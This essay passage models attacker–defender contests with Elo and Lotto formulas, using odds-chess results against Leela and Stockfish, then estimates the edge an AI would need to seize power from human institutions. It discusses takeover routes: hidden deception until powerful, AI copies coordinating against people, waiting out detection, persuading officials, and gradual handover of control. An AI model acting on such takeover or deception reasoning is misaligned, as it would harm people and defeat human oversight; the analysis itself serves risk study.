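A defender can stop every attack sooner if each repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each test tries one at random. If each repair stops only the attack tried, the defender needs about 7,500 tests on average to stop them all. If the attacks fall into 50 families of 20 and each repair stops a whole family, the defender needs about 225 tests on average.

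The result changes if the system keeps growing. Each version that allows longer conversations or adds tools makes new attacks possible. The defender eventually stops each attack, but there may always be others it has not yet stopped. An attacker who needs only one can keep looking among the newest attacks.

Ordinary software has the same problem, because developers keep adding code. If they add g flaws a month and the defender repairs a share ε of the open flaws each month, the number of open flaws settles at g/ε. With 20 new flaws a month and a repair rate of 5%, there are 400 open flaws. If AI doubles the repair rate, the number falls to 200, but if it also doubles the amount of new code, with the same number of flaws per line, the number returns to 400. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Lohn expects AI to produce more products to defend, and more complex ones, but also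 to help designers make them less vulnerable. The paper adds that repairs sometimes introduce new flaws, which breaks the rule that later changes never undo earlier protection.

### When old defences help

A defender benefits most from being established when its defences accumulate while what it has to protect stays the same. A border doesn't get longer as an army grows, so a large enough army can hold all of it. Similarly, a program that nobody changes can become safer with age if someone keeps looking for flaws and every user installs the fixes.

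Suppose two companies use an old program with 1,000 flaws, and its maintainers find and repair 5% of the remaining flaws each month. After five years, the company that installs every patch has 46 flaws left. The other has installed none and still has all 1,000, of which 954 are now public.

An attacker only has to read the patches to find a flaw that works against the second company, but against the first it has to search for flaws that five years of testing have missed. If it can find 5% of the program's original flaws at random, it still has a 91% chance of finding one that works, so the first company needs further layers of defence behind the program.

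## How much chess skill makes up for missing pieces

Chess players have played odds games for centuries. The stronger player starts without some pieces, such as a knight or the queen, and the normal rules otherwise apply. This puts the stronger player in the attacker's position, with more skill but less material, and gives the weaker player a structural advantage. If the same two players adjust the handicap until they score evenly, the result shows how much missing material their difference in skill can offset.

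### Ratings as a contest success function

Chess measures skill by Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A master has a rating of about 2200, an international master about 2400, and a grandmaster usually 2500 or more. If the attacker's rating is R_A and the defender's is R_D, then

P / (1 − P) = 10^((R_A − R_D)/400)

where P is the attacker's expected score, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. This is the difference form with k of about 0.0058 per rating point. It is also a lottery contest if each player's force is 10^(R/400), because a rating is then the logarithm of a force.

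A handicap worth H points acts as a head start in the difference form:

P / (1 − P) = 10^((R_A − R_D − H)/400)

If missing pieces are a handicap worth H rating points, the stronger player needs a rating lead of H to score evenly and a lead of H + 382 points to score 90%. In the lottery version, the same handicap is a defender multiplier of b = 10^(H/400).

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, quotes estimates by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman of how much a knight is worth to different players:

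| Player who receives the extra knight | Value in rating points | Equivalent b |
|---|---|---|
| International master | 1,000 | 316 |
| Rated 1800 | 600 | 32 |
| Rated 1400 | 400 | 10 |
| Rated 1100 | 300 | 5.6 |
| Rated 900 | 200 | 3.2 |
| Average eight-year-old | 50 | 1.3 |

If H were constant, every row would have the same value. Kaufman's explanation is that starting with an extra piece matters less for weaker players because they are more likely to blunder away a piece or more during the game.

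The larger multipliers can't be compared with the 1.3 to 3 estimated for battlefield positions, because they depend on a choice of units. Elo's formula has no separate measure of decisiveness, so instead of treating it as a lottery contest, one could equally define force as 10^(R/800) and set r = 2. That would change b for an international master's extra knight from 316 to 18. Neither figure is a multiple of thinking time or computing power.

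### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, whose rating is about 1100, played odds games against Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of 3549. At equal material, the Elo formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million. The engine ran at the highest level on the chess site Lichess, with one second of calculation per move. The last column gives titotal's estimate of the rating a player would need to do as well without the extra material:

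| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's result | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | A few | Lost all | Not estimated |
| A rook | About 50 | One win, one draw | 2750 |
| Two bishops | 4 | Two wins, two losses | 3549 |
| The queen | 10 | Nine wins, one loss | 3900 |

titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30. Exchanging all the knights and bishops leaves 27 against 18. The lead is still nine points, but it has grown from 30% to 50% of the opponent's material. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, makes the same point from the other side: being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. Material on the board therefore behaves more like force in the ratio form, even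 though ratings follow the difference form.

The rook was worth less than its nominal value because it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material, and often lost most of the lead before the rook could help.

titotal concluded that at some level of material imbalance no amount of skill is enough, and offered this as a reason to doubt that a far more intelligent AI would necessarily defeat humans with far more resources. The experiment supports the first claim for this engine and this player. The samples are small, however, and titotal warns that Elo predictions are crude for very large gaps. The results also disagree with Kaufman's scale. They make a rook worth about 1,650 points to a player rated 1100, while Kaufman values a knight at only about 300 points for such a player. One likely reason is that Stockfish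 plays far below its usual strength when it starts without a piece.

### Engines that expect mistakes

The main objection to the experiment is that Stockfish looks for the best move against perfect replies. An engine without its queen loses to perfect replies whatever it does, so its search favours moves that delay defeat over moves a human would find hard to answer. titotal noticed this and suggested that a grandmaster might do better than the engine by setting traps suited to the opponent.

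Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, originally had the same weakness. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, explains that searching deeper "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless". The project therefore limited Leela to 800 positions per move at queen odds and 20,000 at knight odds, which takes about a second.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found a way to search deeper without this problem. After Leela has examined a set number of continuations from one of the opponent's turns, it freezes the proportions in which it has explored the replies. It then keeps sampling replies in those proportions, even if a longer search shows that some are mistakes. Leela's own moves still benefit from the full search. Against a fixed opponent at queen odds, the two methods won as follows:

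| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search that expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

These figures also give a rough r for computing power. If the percentages are expected scores, searching 200 times as many positions with the new method multiplies the odds by 7.7, so r is about 0.4. At that rate, going from an even score to 90% takes about 300 times as much computation. With ordinary search, extra computation beyond 800 positions worsened the results. This is one program against one opponent, but it shows that how an attacker uses extra computing power can matter more than how much it has. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against humans online.

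Training also made a large difference. Volunteers trained new networks on between 100,000 and 500,000 games, according to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. In these games, Leela usually started with a piece missing and played against a program that imitated human play.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports two matches at knight odds that show the effect of this training. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara beat a version without it, scoring 4.5 out of 6 in the blitz games, in which each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move. In December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, scored 2 out of 10 against a trained version at the same speed. By the Elo formula, the trained version performed about 430 points better at the same handicap, although 16 games are too few to measure the difference precisely.

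The objection greatly weakens titotal's result at queen odds. A 90% score for a player rated 1100 implies that someone rated about 720 would break even against Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that by December 2025 a human needed to be close to international master level, roughly 1,700 points higher, to break even against Leela at queen odds in blitz. Even if the faster games account for 600 of those points, a gap of about a thousand remains.

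Better training and search have greatly increased the handicap Leela can overcome, but it still loses when the handicap is large enough. How large depends on the opponent and the time available.

### Records against strong players

Kaufman tunes the odds versions of Leela and runs them on home computers, so most of the match records come from him or the Leela project. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the knight-odds games of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, and others in the world's top 50. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) gives the results of Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated near 2480, at three handicaps. *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) includes a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

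In the table, "10 + 3" means ten minutes for the game plus three seconds per move. The last column converts each score into rating points and is negative where the human did better.

| Handicap | Human's time | Human players | Human score | Leela's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 + 2 | Top 50, 80 games | 4% | 550 |
| Knight | 3 + 2 | Nakamura, 16 games | 12.5% | 340 |
| Knight | 10 + 3 | Benjamin, 77 games | 10% | 370 |
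| Knight | 15 + 10 | Lenderman, 18 games | 17% | 280 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 + 2 | Top 50, 59 games | 25% | 190 |
| Rook | 3 + 2 | Nakamura, 14 games | 32% | 130 |
| Rook | 10 + 3 | Benjamin | 28% | 160 |
| Rook | 90 + 30 | Average rating 2166, 31 games | 29% | 155 |
| Queen | 10 + 3 | Benjamin | 94% | −480 |

Results from one player at several handicaps are the most useful, because that player's skill stays roughly the same. Giving up a rook instead of a knight lowered Leela's performance by about 210 points against both Nakamura and Benjamin, and by about 360 against the top 50 as a group. The Nakamura comparison is imperfect because he had the first move in eight of the rook-odds games and Leela ran on faster hardware. Giving up the queen instead of a rook lowered Leela's performance by a further 640 points against Benjamin.

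Kaufman now values a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8 in the starting position, in units of one particular pawn. On this scale, Benjamin's results imply about 210 rating points per unit between knight and rook and 160 between rook and queen. The agreement isn't independent evidence, because Kaufman based the values on the odds games.

Queen odds are much harder for humans at faster speeds. Nakamura only drew a match of bullet chess, in which players have about a minute each. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman puts the best human score in bullet at almost 35% among players with at least ten games.

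In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more than half the points over 30 consecutive games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, with a blitz rating above 2700, had a winning score, 20 to 14. The next best score was 25 to 32. Leela used a network trained for rook odds, so one trained for this handicap might have done better.

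### Skill, time and knowledge of the opponent

A defender needs skill to use a material lead. In the Jerusalem tournament, Leela started without a rook and the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. No human won with a Stockfish-measured accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90% to 92%. In most of Leela's wins, its opponent's small errors reduced the lead until one serious mistake made the game close.

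More time reduces those errors. An early project post, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, points out that anyone strong enough to win at knight odds in long games must be evenly matched at some faster speed. Nakamura scored 12.5% with three minutes plus two seconds per move, and Kaufman judged that he would be about level with ten minutes plus five seconds. If so, the extra time is worth about 340 rating points at the same handicap.

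For classical games, in which players have an hour or more, Kaufman estimates that a player rated 2400 would break even against Leela at rook odds and one rated 2600 at knight odds. At rook odds, Leela's results corresponded to a rating of 2909 in blitz against the top 50 and 2321 in the slower Jerusalem games. Kaufman concludes that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans, compared with the usual estimate of 500 for ordinary chess.

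That comparison probably overstates the effect of time, because the opponents differed too. Many of the untitled players in Jerusalem were young and probably stronger than their ratings. Leela's results there against the titled players alone corresponded to a rating of 2417, which would cut the difference to about 490.

The figure is higher against titled players partly because Leela has no information about its opponent's strength. Its settings suit an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept these draws, but stronger ones play on. An attacker that overestimates its opponent can therefore give up points it could have won.

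Underestimating the opponent also hurts results. In January 2025 Benjamin played eight knight-odds games against Leela, with an hour plus 30 seconds per move. Leela was set up to face a grandmaster playing much faster, and it did poorly on the first day. Kaufman then raised the search limit from 20,000 positions to 30,000, because Benjamin could see further ahead than the original settings allowed for. Leela won the rest of the match by one game, though Kaufman says luck may explain the improvement.

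Kaufman reports that Leela's odds versions also do far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games, so their success doesn't depend only on human psychology. They seem to exploit their opponents' limited foresight, which a program can have too.

### What chess leaves out

Both chess players can see the whole board. In other contests, such as the General Lotto game, either side can benefit from having information the other side lacks. Chess players can also roughly judge an opponent's strength from titles and ratings, whereas a defender may not know that a capable attacker exists.

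The rules of chess fix the possible moves. Leela can't invent a new piece, and it can recover from a lost position only if its opponent makes a mistake. In a war or on a computer network, a skilled attacker may find a method that nobody thought to guard against. The defender may have new options too, such as disconnecting a system or changing the law.

Forces in chess grow only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes a stronger piece, which rarely happens. In a longer conflict, a side can invest its resources, so a large initial lead may widen or disappear. For example, if a defender has a hundred times the attacker's resources and doubles them every ten years, an attacker that doubles its own every year catches up in about seven and a half years.

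Being able to choose when to fight is valuable. An odds game starts when the handicap is at its largest, but in other contests a weaker attacker can wait, hide or make allies first. A defender that notices this can strike early, while its lead is greatest.

Both sides in odds chess can also practise. By December 2025, the odds versions of Leela had played a million games, which gave the project plenty of evidence for improving their openings and settings. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day of the queen-for-knight challenge, and credited his later success partly to the many bullet games he had played against Leela at full queen odds.

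## How large an edge an AI would need over human institutions

An AI that tried to take power from human governments and companies would have no agreed rules, unlike a player in odds chess, who knows which pieces are missing and what counts as a win. People who study the question disagree about what the AI would have to capture. The contest formulas can show how much the size of the edge it needs depends on that disagreement, but first each feature of society must be represented in them. Here the attacker is one AI system or several acting together, and the defender is every human institution that would resist, along with any AI tools it uses.

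### Where each feature of society fits

| Feature of society | Closest term in the models | Why the match is arguable |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Defender multiplier, b | Whoever captures the office gets the multiplier |
| Physical possession | Head start, h | An off switch works only if someone uses it |
| Existing stocks and forces | Resources, part of D | Much of the total could not join the defence |
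| Dispersed power centres | Separate fronts, every-front rule | Some may give up when others fall |
| Backups | Extra fronts, or repair | Copies can share a flaw |
| Human approval steps | Layers in series | Approvers may rely on the same adviser |

Legal authority multiplies the defender's effort only while the defender holds it. If an attacker gained a judge's cooperation, for example, the defender's multiplier of 3 could pass to the attacker. That would change b from 3 to one third and cut every required ratio ninefold. The law also restrains the defender. Police usually need another country's consent to seize servers there, while an attacker that ignores the law doesn't have to wait.

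Humans own the data centres, power stations and weapons. The locks and walls around them are a head start, but an off switch fits better in D because it gives no protection until someone decides to use it. Armies, police forces and money belong in D too, but their total overstates the defence because not all of them help against every attack (a navy can't protect a stock exchange, for example).

About 200 governments hold power separately. Each counts as a separate front under the every-front rule only if it could undo the attacker's victory on its own, which is doubtful for a small state without an army. Backups add fronts when the attacker has to destroy every copy of something, such as a land registry. Backups also allow repair, which sends the attacker back to the first layer.

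Approval rules can favour the defender or the attacker. If five officials must all agree to an action, the attacker has to win over every one of them, but if any one of them can authorise it alone, the attacker has to win over only the weakest. Many institutions use both kinds of rule. For example, a company may require two signatures for a large payment but let any administrator reset a password.

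In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend several controls for AI. Circuit breakers automatically stop an operation when it crosses a limit, which gives defenders more time, as a layer of defence does. Reversible actions let defenders repair damage. "Least privilege" limits each system's access to what its task requires, which keeps fronts separate because breaking into one system doesn't open the others.

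### Three rules for the same attacker

Suppose the defender has a multiplier of 3, the top of the range from the battle records, and the attacker wants a 90% chance of success. In the General Lotto game, the required ratio on a single front that decides everything is

A/D = b / (2(1 − P)) = 3 / 0.2 = 15

With ten fronts, having to win all of them multiplies this ratio by ten, and having to win only one divides it by ten. The last column shows how skilled an attacker must be, relative to the defender, if it starts with 1% of the defender's resources:

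| What the attacker must win | Required ratio, 50% | Required ratio, 90% | Skill multiplier for 90%, with 1% of the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten fronts | 0.3 | 1.5 | 150 |
| A single decisive front | 3 | 15 | 1,500 |
| All of ten fronts | 30 | 150 | 15,000 |

The choice of winning rule changes the required edge by a factor of 100, or 900 with 30 fronts. Moving b across its whole range of 1.3 to 3 changes it by a factor of 2.3, and requiring a 90% chance of winning instead of an even one changes it by a factor of five. The attacker's starting share also matters a great deal, but people can at least estimate resources by counting money, computers and soldiers, while they have no comparable way to determine which rule applies.

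The gap widens when luck matters more on each front. If each front is a lottery contest and both sides spread their forces evenly, the ratios needed for a 90% chance of winning are about 0.8, 27 and 283.

A real takeover would probably mix the rules. If an attacker had to gain control in five areas, such as finance and communications, but could enter each at any of four points, the five areas would count as 1.25 fronts. The required ratio would then be about 19, close to the figure for a single front. A long list of things an attacker must control therefore doesn't establish that the required ratio is high, because the number of ways into each matters just as much.

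### A multiplier without a unit

A multiplier of 1,500 doesn't correspond to any test score. IQ ranks people against one another and has no true zero, so an IQ of 200 isn't twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale at all, especially across species.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that doubts about measuring intelligence on a single scale matter only in close cases. Size has several dimensions too, but everyone would call a jumbo jet larger than a person. This is a good defence of the claim that an AI could be more intelligent than any human, but the contest formulas need a ratio, not just a ranking, and the ratio depends on the dimension measured. A jumbo jet is about 40 times as long as a person is tall and more than 2,000 times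 as heavy. An AI might likewise write software a thousand times as fast as a person but negotiate only slightly better.

The multiplier is also relative to a defender who has AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. That may be too strong, but even partial help would matter. Suppose an attacker is 1,500 times as effective as unaided humans and defenders with AI tools are 100 times as effective, so the relative multiplier is 15. An attacker with 1% of the defender's resources then has a 2.5% chance of winning on a single decisive front, down from 90% against unaided humans.

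### What extinction would require

A team at the research organisation RAND used the most demanding definition of success for an AI, killing every human being. In a 2025 report, the team examined how an AI might do this through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, summarises the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

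The team expected some people to survive a nuclear war, including the fallout and the nuclear winter. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 warheads, but people live too far apart for everyone to be a target. Disease was a plausible threat, although a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would also leave survivors. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable if an AI could organise their production on an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

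Vermeer lists four things the AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade humans to help and to conceal the plan, and the ability to keep going without humans. The attempt fails if any one is missing, which resembles the every-front rule, although the first item is a motive rather than a contest. An AI with an 80% chance of having each would have a 41% chance of having all four if the chances were independent, and an 80% chance if the four always came together. The four are probably correlated to some extent, since an AI that can persuade people can use those people to gain control of physical systems.

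The isolated communities are the clearest case of the every-front rule. Suppose 800,000 survivors lived in 200 separate groups of 4,000. With b = 3, an attacker would need 3,000 times their combined force for a 90% chance of defeating every group. But this high ratio would offer little protection, because the survivors might have only a ten-thousandth of humanity's original force, and the attacker would then need less than a third of what humanity had at the start.

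### Taking control without killing everyone

In its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory argues that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. It cites the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150. An AI that gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also asks why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods that RAND examined.

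The Dutch example supports part of this argument, because it shows that an attacker can win a front by convincing the defender that resistance is pointless. Counting the people or places an attacker would have to destroy therefore overstates the task. But a German army was already fighting in the country, and the Netherlands was only one front in a larger war, which Germany lost five years later.

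RAND's findings are compatible with the claim that an AI could take control, because RAND deliberately excluded catastrophes that left survivors. The disagreement is over which outcome matters, and in the model that choice determines the number of fronts. An attacker that only needs control can succeed even if a remote village survives. If control also gives it unlimited time, it can take on the remaining fronts one at a time with its whole force.

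titotal's conclusion from odds chess, that some material deficits are too large for any amount of skill, points the other way. A takeover has a further difficulty that chess lacks. Some steps depend on facts that thought alone can't supply, such as how a new material behaves or how a particular general will react under pressure. The attacker has to experiment, which takes time and may reveal the plan. After one failed attempt, governments would probably watch other AI systems more closely, so a second attacker would face a stronger defence.

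### Keeping capable systems away from power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will become steadily more capable, but hope to prevent capable systems from acquiring power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In the contest formula, this means letting the skill multiplier rise while keeping the attacker's resources small. With a multiplier of 100, an AI needs 1.5% of the defender's resources for a 90% chance of winning one front out of ten, but 150% for a 90% chance of winning all ten.

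They expect organisations to withhold power from untested AI systems because such systems are bad for business. An AI has to perform reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down. Existing financial controls and safety rules add further protection.

A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass these early tests, so a long record of good behaviour is by itself only weak evidence that a system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. Whether these methods are enough depends on how good they become.

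AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious institutions, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. It expects the most important users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. The US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in 2025. If an AI needed to capture only one such institution, the caution of hospitals and banks would hardly matter.

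These figures measure how much people use AI, not how much control it has. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still decides what to prescribe. But *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly excludes military AI, so its argument doesn't cover militaries, the institutions with the most force.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have weak defences. But they argue that restricting access to advanced models would gain only a few months, because openly available models follow closely behind. They call that approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and would prefer to spread defences across society.

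Whether spreading defences helps depends on the attacker's aim. An extortionist who needs to break into only one hospital will look for the one whose defences improved least. An attacker that wants to control a country gains little from a single hospital, so it has to overcome the improved defences in many places. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little of this work so far. The work requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas an order to an AI company requires only one decision.

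### One decisive front

The opposing case begins with the claim that nobody can list all the fronts. An introduction by AISafety.info compares a superintelligent AI to a chess grandmaster. A beginner can't predict the grandmaster's winning moves, because anyone who could would play just as well, but the beginner can predict the loss. The argument applies only where many strategies are possible, and AISafety.info thinks the real world is easily complex enough. Its examples include hacking, making money in financial markets and developing new weapons. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, holds that strong superiority in one or two respects may be enough.

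In the formulas, D is zero on an unforeseen front, so only a head start that someone built for another reason can protect it. A single front that is both undefended and decisive would make most of the calculations above irrelevant. Attackers often find unguarded weaknesses, but few of these lead to control of a country.

The grandmaster comparison also assumes equal material. Joel Benjamin won easily against Leela at queen odds, though he couldn't have predicted its moves either.

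AISafety.info also compares humans with chimpanzees, which humans would defeat even if the numbers were equal. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to tools and knowledge, which have improved vastly since our distant ancestors while our biology has changed little. If they are right, the comparison shows the value of accumulated technology more than that of intelligence. An AI could use much of that technology too, since humans have written down how it works. It would be at a disadvantage only where knowledge is unwritten or where people physically control the equipment.

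### Numbers, growth and timing

Holden Karnofsky argues on the blog Cold Takes that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computers that trained the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies would outnumber US military personnel by more than a hundred to one and equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more computers.

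Karnofsky doesn't turn this into a chance of winning, but the Lotto formulas can. The table takes the 5% figure, treats each copy as equal to one person and keeps b at 3:

| The two sides | A/D | Any one of ten fronts | A single decisive front | All of ten fronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All working-age people resist | 0.05 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| AI copies grow to match their number | 1 | 85% | 17% | 1.7% |
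| Original copies, 1% of people resist | 5 | 97% | 70% | 8% |

The last row arguably describes the defender most realistically, since most people have jobs unrelated to defence. But it is generous to the attacker, because software copies can't guard a bridge or carry a rifle without robots or human helpers. Numbers alone give the AI a good chance if it needs to win only one front, but not if it must win all ten.

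Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among AI systems doesn't help humans if the systems coordinate against them. He is responding to the common objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. If the systems coordinate, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

The reply depends heavily on how completely the AI systems coordinate. Suppose they have ten times the force of humans. If all of them attack, the ratio of attacking to defending force (A/D) is 10, and the attackers have an 85% chance of winning on a single decisive front. If a tenth of them defend humans, A/D falls to 4.5 and the chance to 67%. If half do, A/D is 0.83 and the chance is 14%. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for a similar reason that several competing superintelligences would be safer for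 humanity than one, but they add that a long war between such systems could still destroy humanity as a bystander.

Their model of conflict between two AI systems measures the contest in time instead of force. The system that starts first attacks successfully if

attack time < lag time + defence time

where the lag is how far behind the second system starts. They don't apply this to human institutions, but a similar rule would hold if the lag were the time people took to notice a threat. If an attack takes 30 days, and institutions need 15 days to notice it and 20 to respond, it succeeds. If they notice it within nine days, it fails. The rule leaves out luck and partial defences, so it can't give the chance of success for a given lead in force. It does show how a defender could have ample force and still lose.

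An attacker that chooses when to strike can also wait until the defender is weak. If a crisis temporarily cut the defender's available force to a third, the attacker would need 5 times the defender's normal force on a single front, instead of 15 times.

An AI could also wait while its resources grow. Suppose an attacker has 1% of the defender's resources but is ten times as skilled, and its resources double every year relative to the defender's. It would have a 90% chance of success after about four years if it needed to win any one of ten fronts, about seven years if there were a single decisive front, and about ten and a half years if it had to win all ten. Winning all ten requires a hundred times the resource ratio needed to win any one, but at this growth rate the difference adds less than seven years.

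Waiting is risky for an AI planning an attack. Its developers may replace it, another AI may overtake it, and people may notice its growing wealth. An AI that expected to be replaced soon might attack before it was ready, which would give humans a warning. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could always act on them. In revolutions and civil wars, people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together.

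### Control that humans hand over

An AI might gain control without having to defeat anyone. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) describes one group of experts who expect humans to hand over control gradually. As AI becomes more effective, organisations will delegate more decisions to it, until they can't manage without it. Competition would make this worse, because a general who insists on human decisions, for example, may fear losing to an enemy who doesn't.

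This changes the calculation because each transfer reduces the defender's resources as well as adding to the attacker's. If AI systems control a share s of society's resources and use them m times as well, then A/D = ms / (1 − s). The share they need for a 90% chance, with b = 3, is:

| Skill multiplier m | Any one of ten fronts | A single decisive front | All of ten fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 94% | 99% |
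| 10 | 13% | 60% | 94% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 13% | 60% |

Under the every-front rule, even an AI a hundred times as skilled as its opponents (m = 100) would need 60% of society's resources, so people would have to hand over a great deal before an open attack became likely to succeed. But the defenders' advantage may not stay at b = 3 as they do so. If AI systems ran the courts, the police and the power grid, they would gain the advantages of legal authority and possession along with the resources. If b fell to one third, the same AI would need only 14% of resources to win on all ten fronts.

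Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep humans in control because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes, and they predict that overseeing AI will become a growing part of human work. That incentive weakens as systems make fewer mistakes, because checking their decisions seems less worthwhile and a company that checks less can undercut one that checks more. The outcome probably depends on whether regulators require oversight that companies would otherwise abandon.

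Amadori and colleagues describe a different view, in which the first country to build superintelligence could neutralise its rivals' defences quickly and cheaply. In the model, new weapons would push b far below 1 on every front at once. Supporters of this view expect humans to remain in charge of the winning AI, so the losers would be other humans. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without letting any one actor prevail over all others.

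### Persuasion as one front

Persuasion is on Vermeer's list of requirements and AISafety.info's list of strategies, and experiments have measured it better than any other part of a takeover. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The debaters could choose the political issues, prepare in advance and win up to £1,000. Each figure shows how far opinion moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else:

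| Persuader | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When held to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. An attacker could still use the extra volume, but the experiment gives no evidence that the AI made better use of each word.

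Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the change in opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These volunteers had agreed to a conversation about politics, which an attacker can't count on. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

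On the full scale of attitudes, the hidden effort had a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, partly because many people never encountered the topic. Only a third of the treated group had encountered it after five weeks, and 40% never did, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if the whole effect came from the 60% who encountered the topic, the effect on them was only about a sixth as large as that of the open conversation. The chatbot mentioned the subject only in passing, so it didn't make the large number of arguments that made AI persuasive in the other experiment.

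Covertly changing a whole population's mind therefore looks difficult. Persuading a few people with authority is a different task, and neither experiment tested it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to testing this by letting participants donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised more than three times as much as professional fundraisers. But people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier test of this kind, so the result doesn't show that an AI could persuade an official to break the law.

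If an AI could persuade officials, the number of approvals it needed would matter greatly. Among study participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. As an illustration, assume that officials are as easy to persuade as these participants and decide independently. If all five officials in a group had to approve, the AI would succeed 2.5% of the time, and a human with the 24% success rate would succeed 0.08% of the time. If one approval were enough, the AI would succeed 96% of the time and the human 75%.

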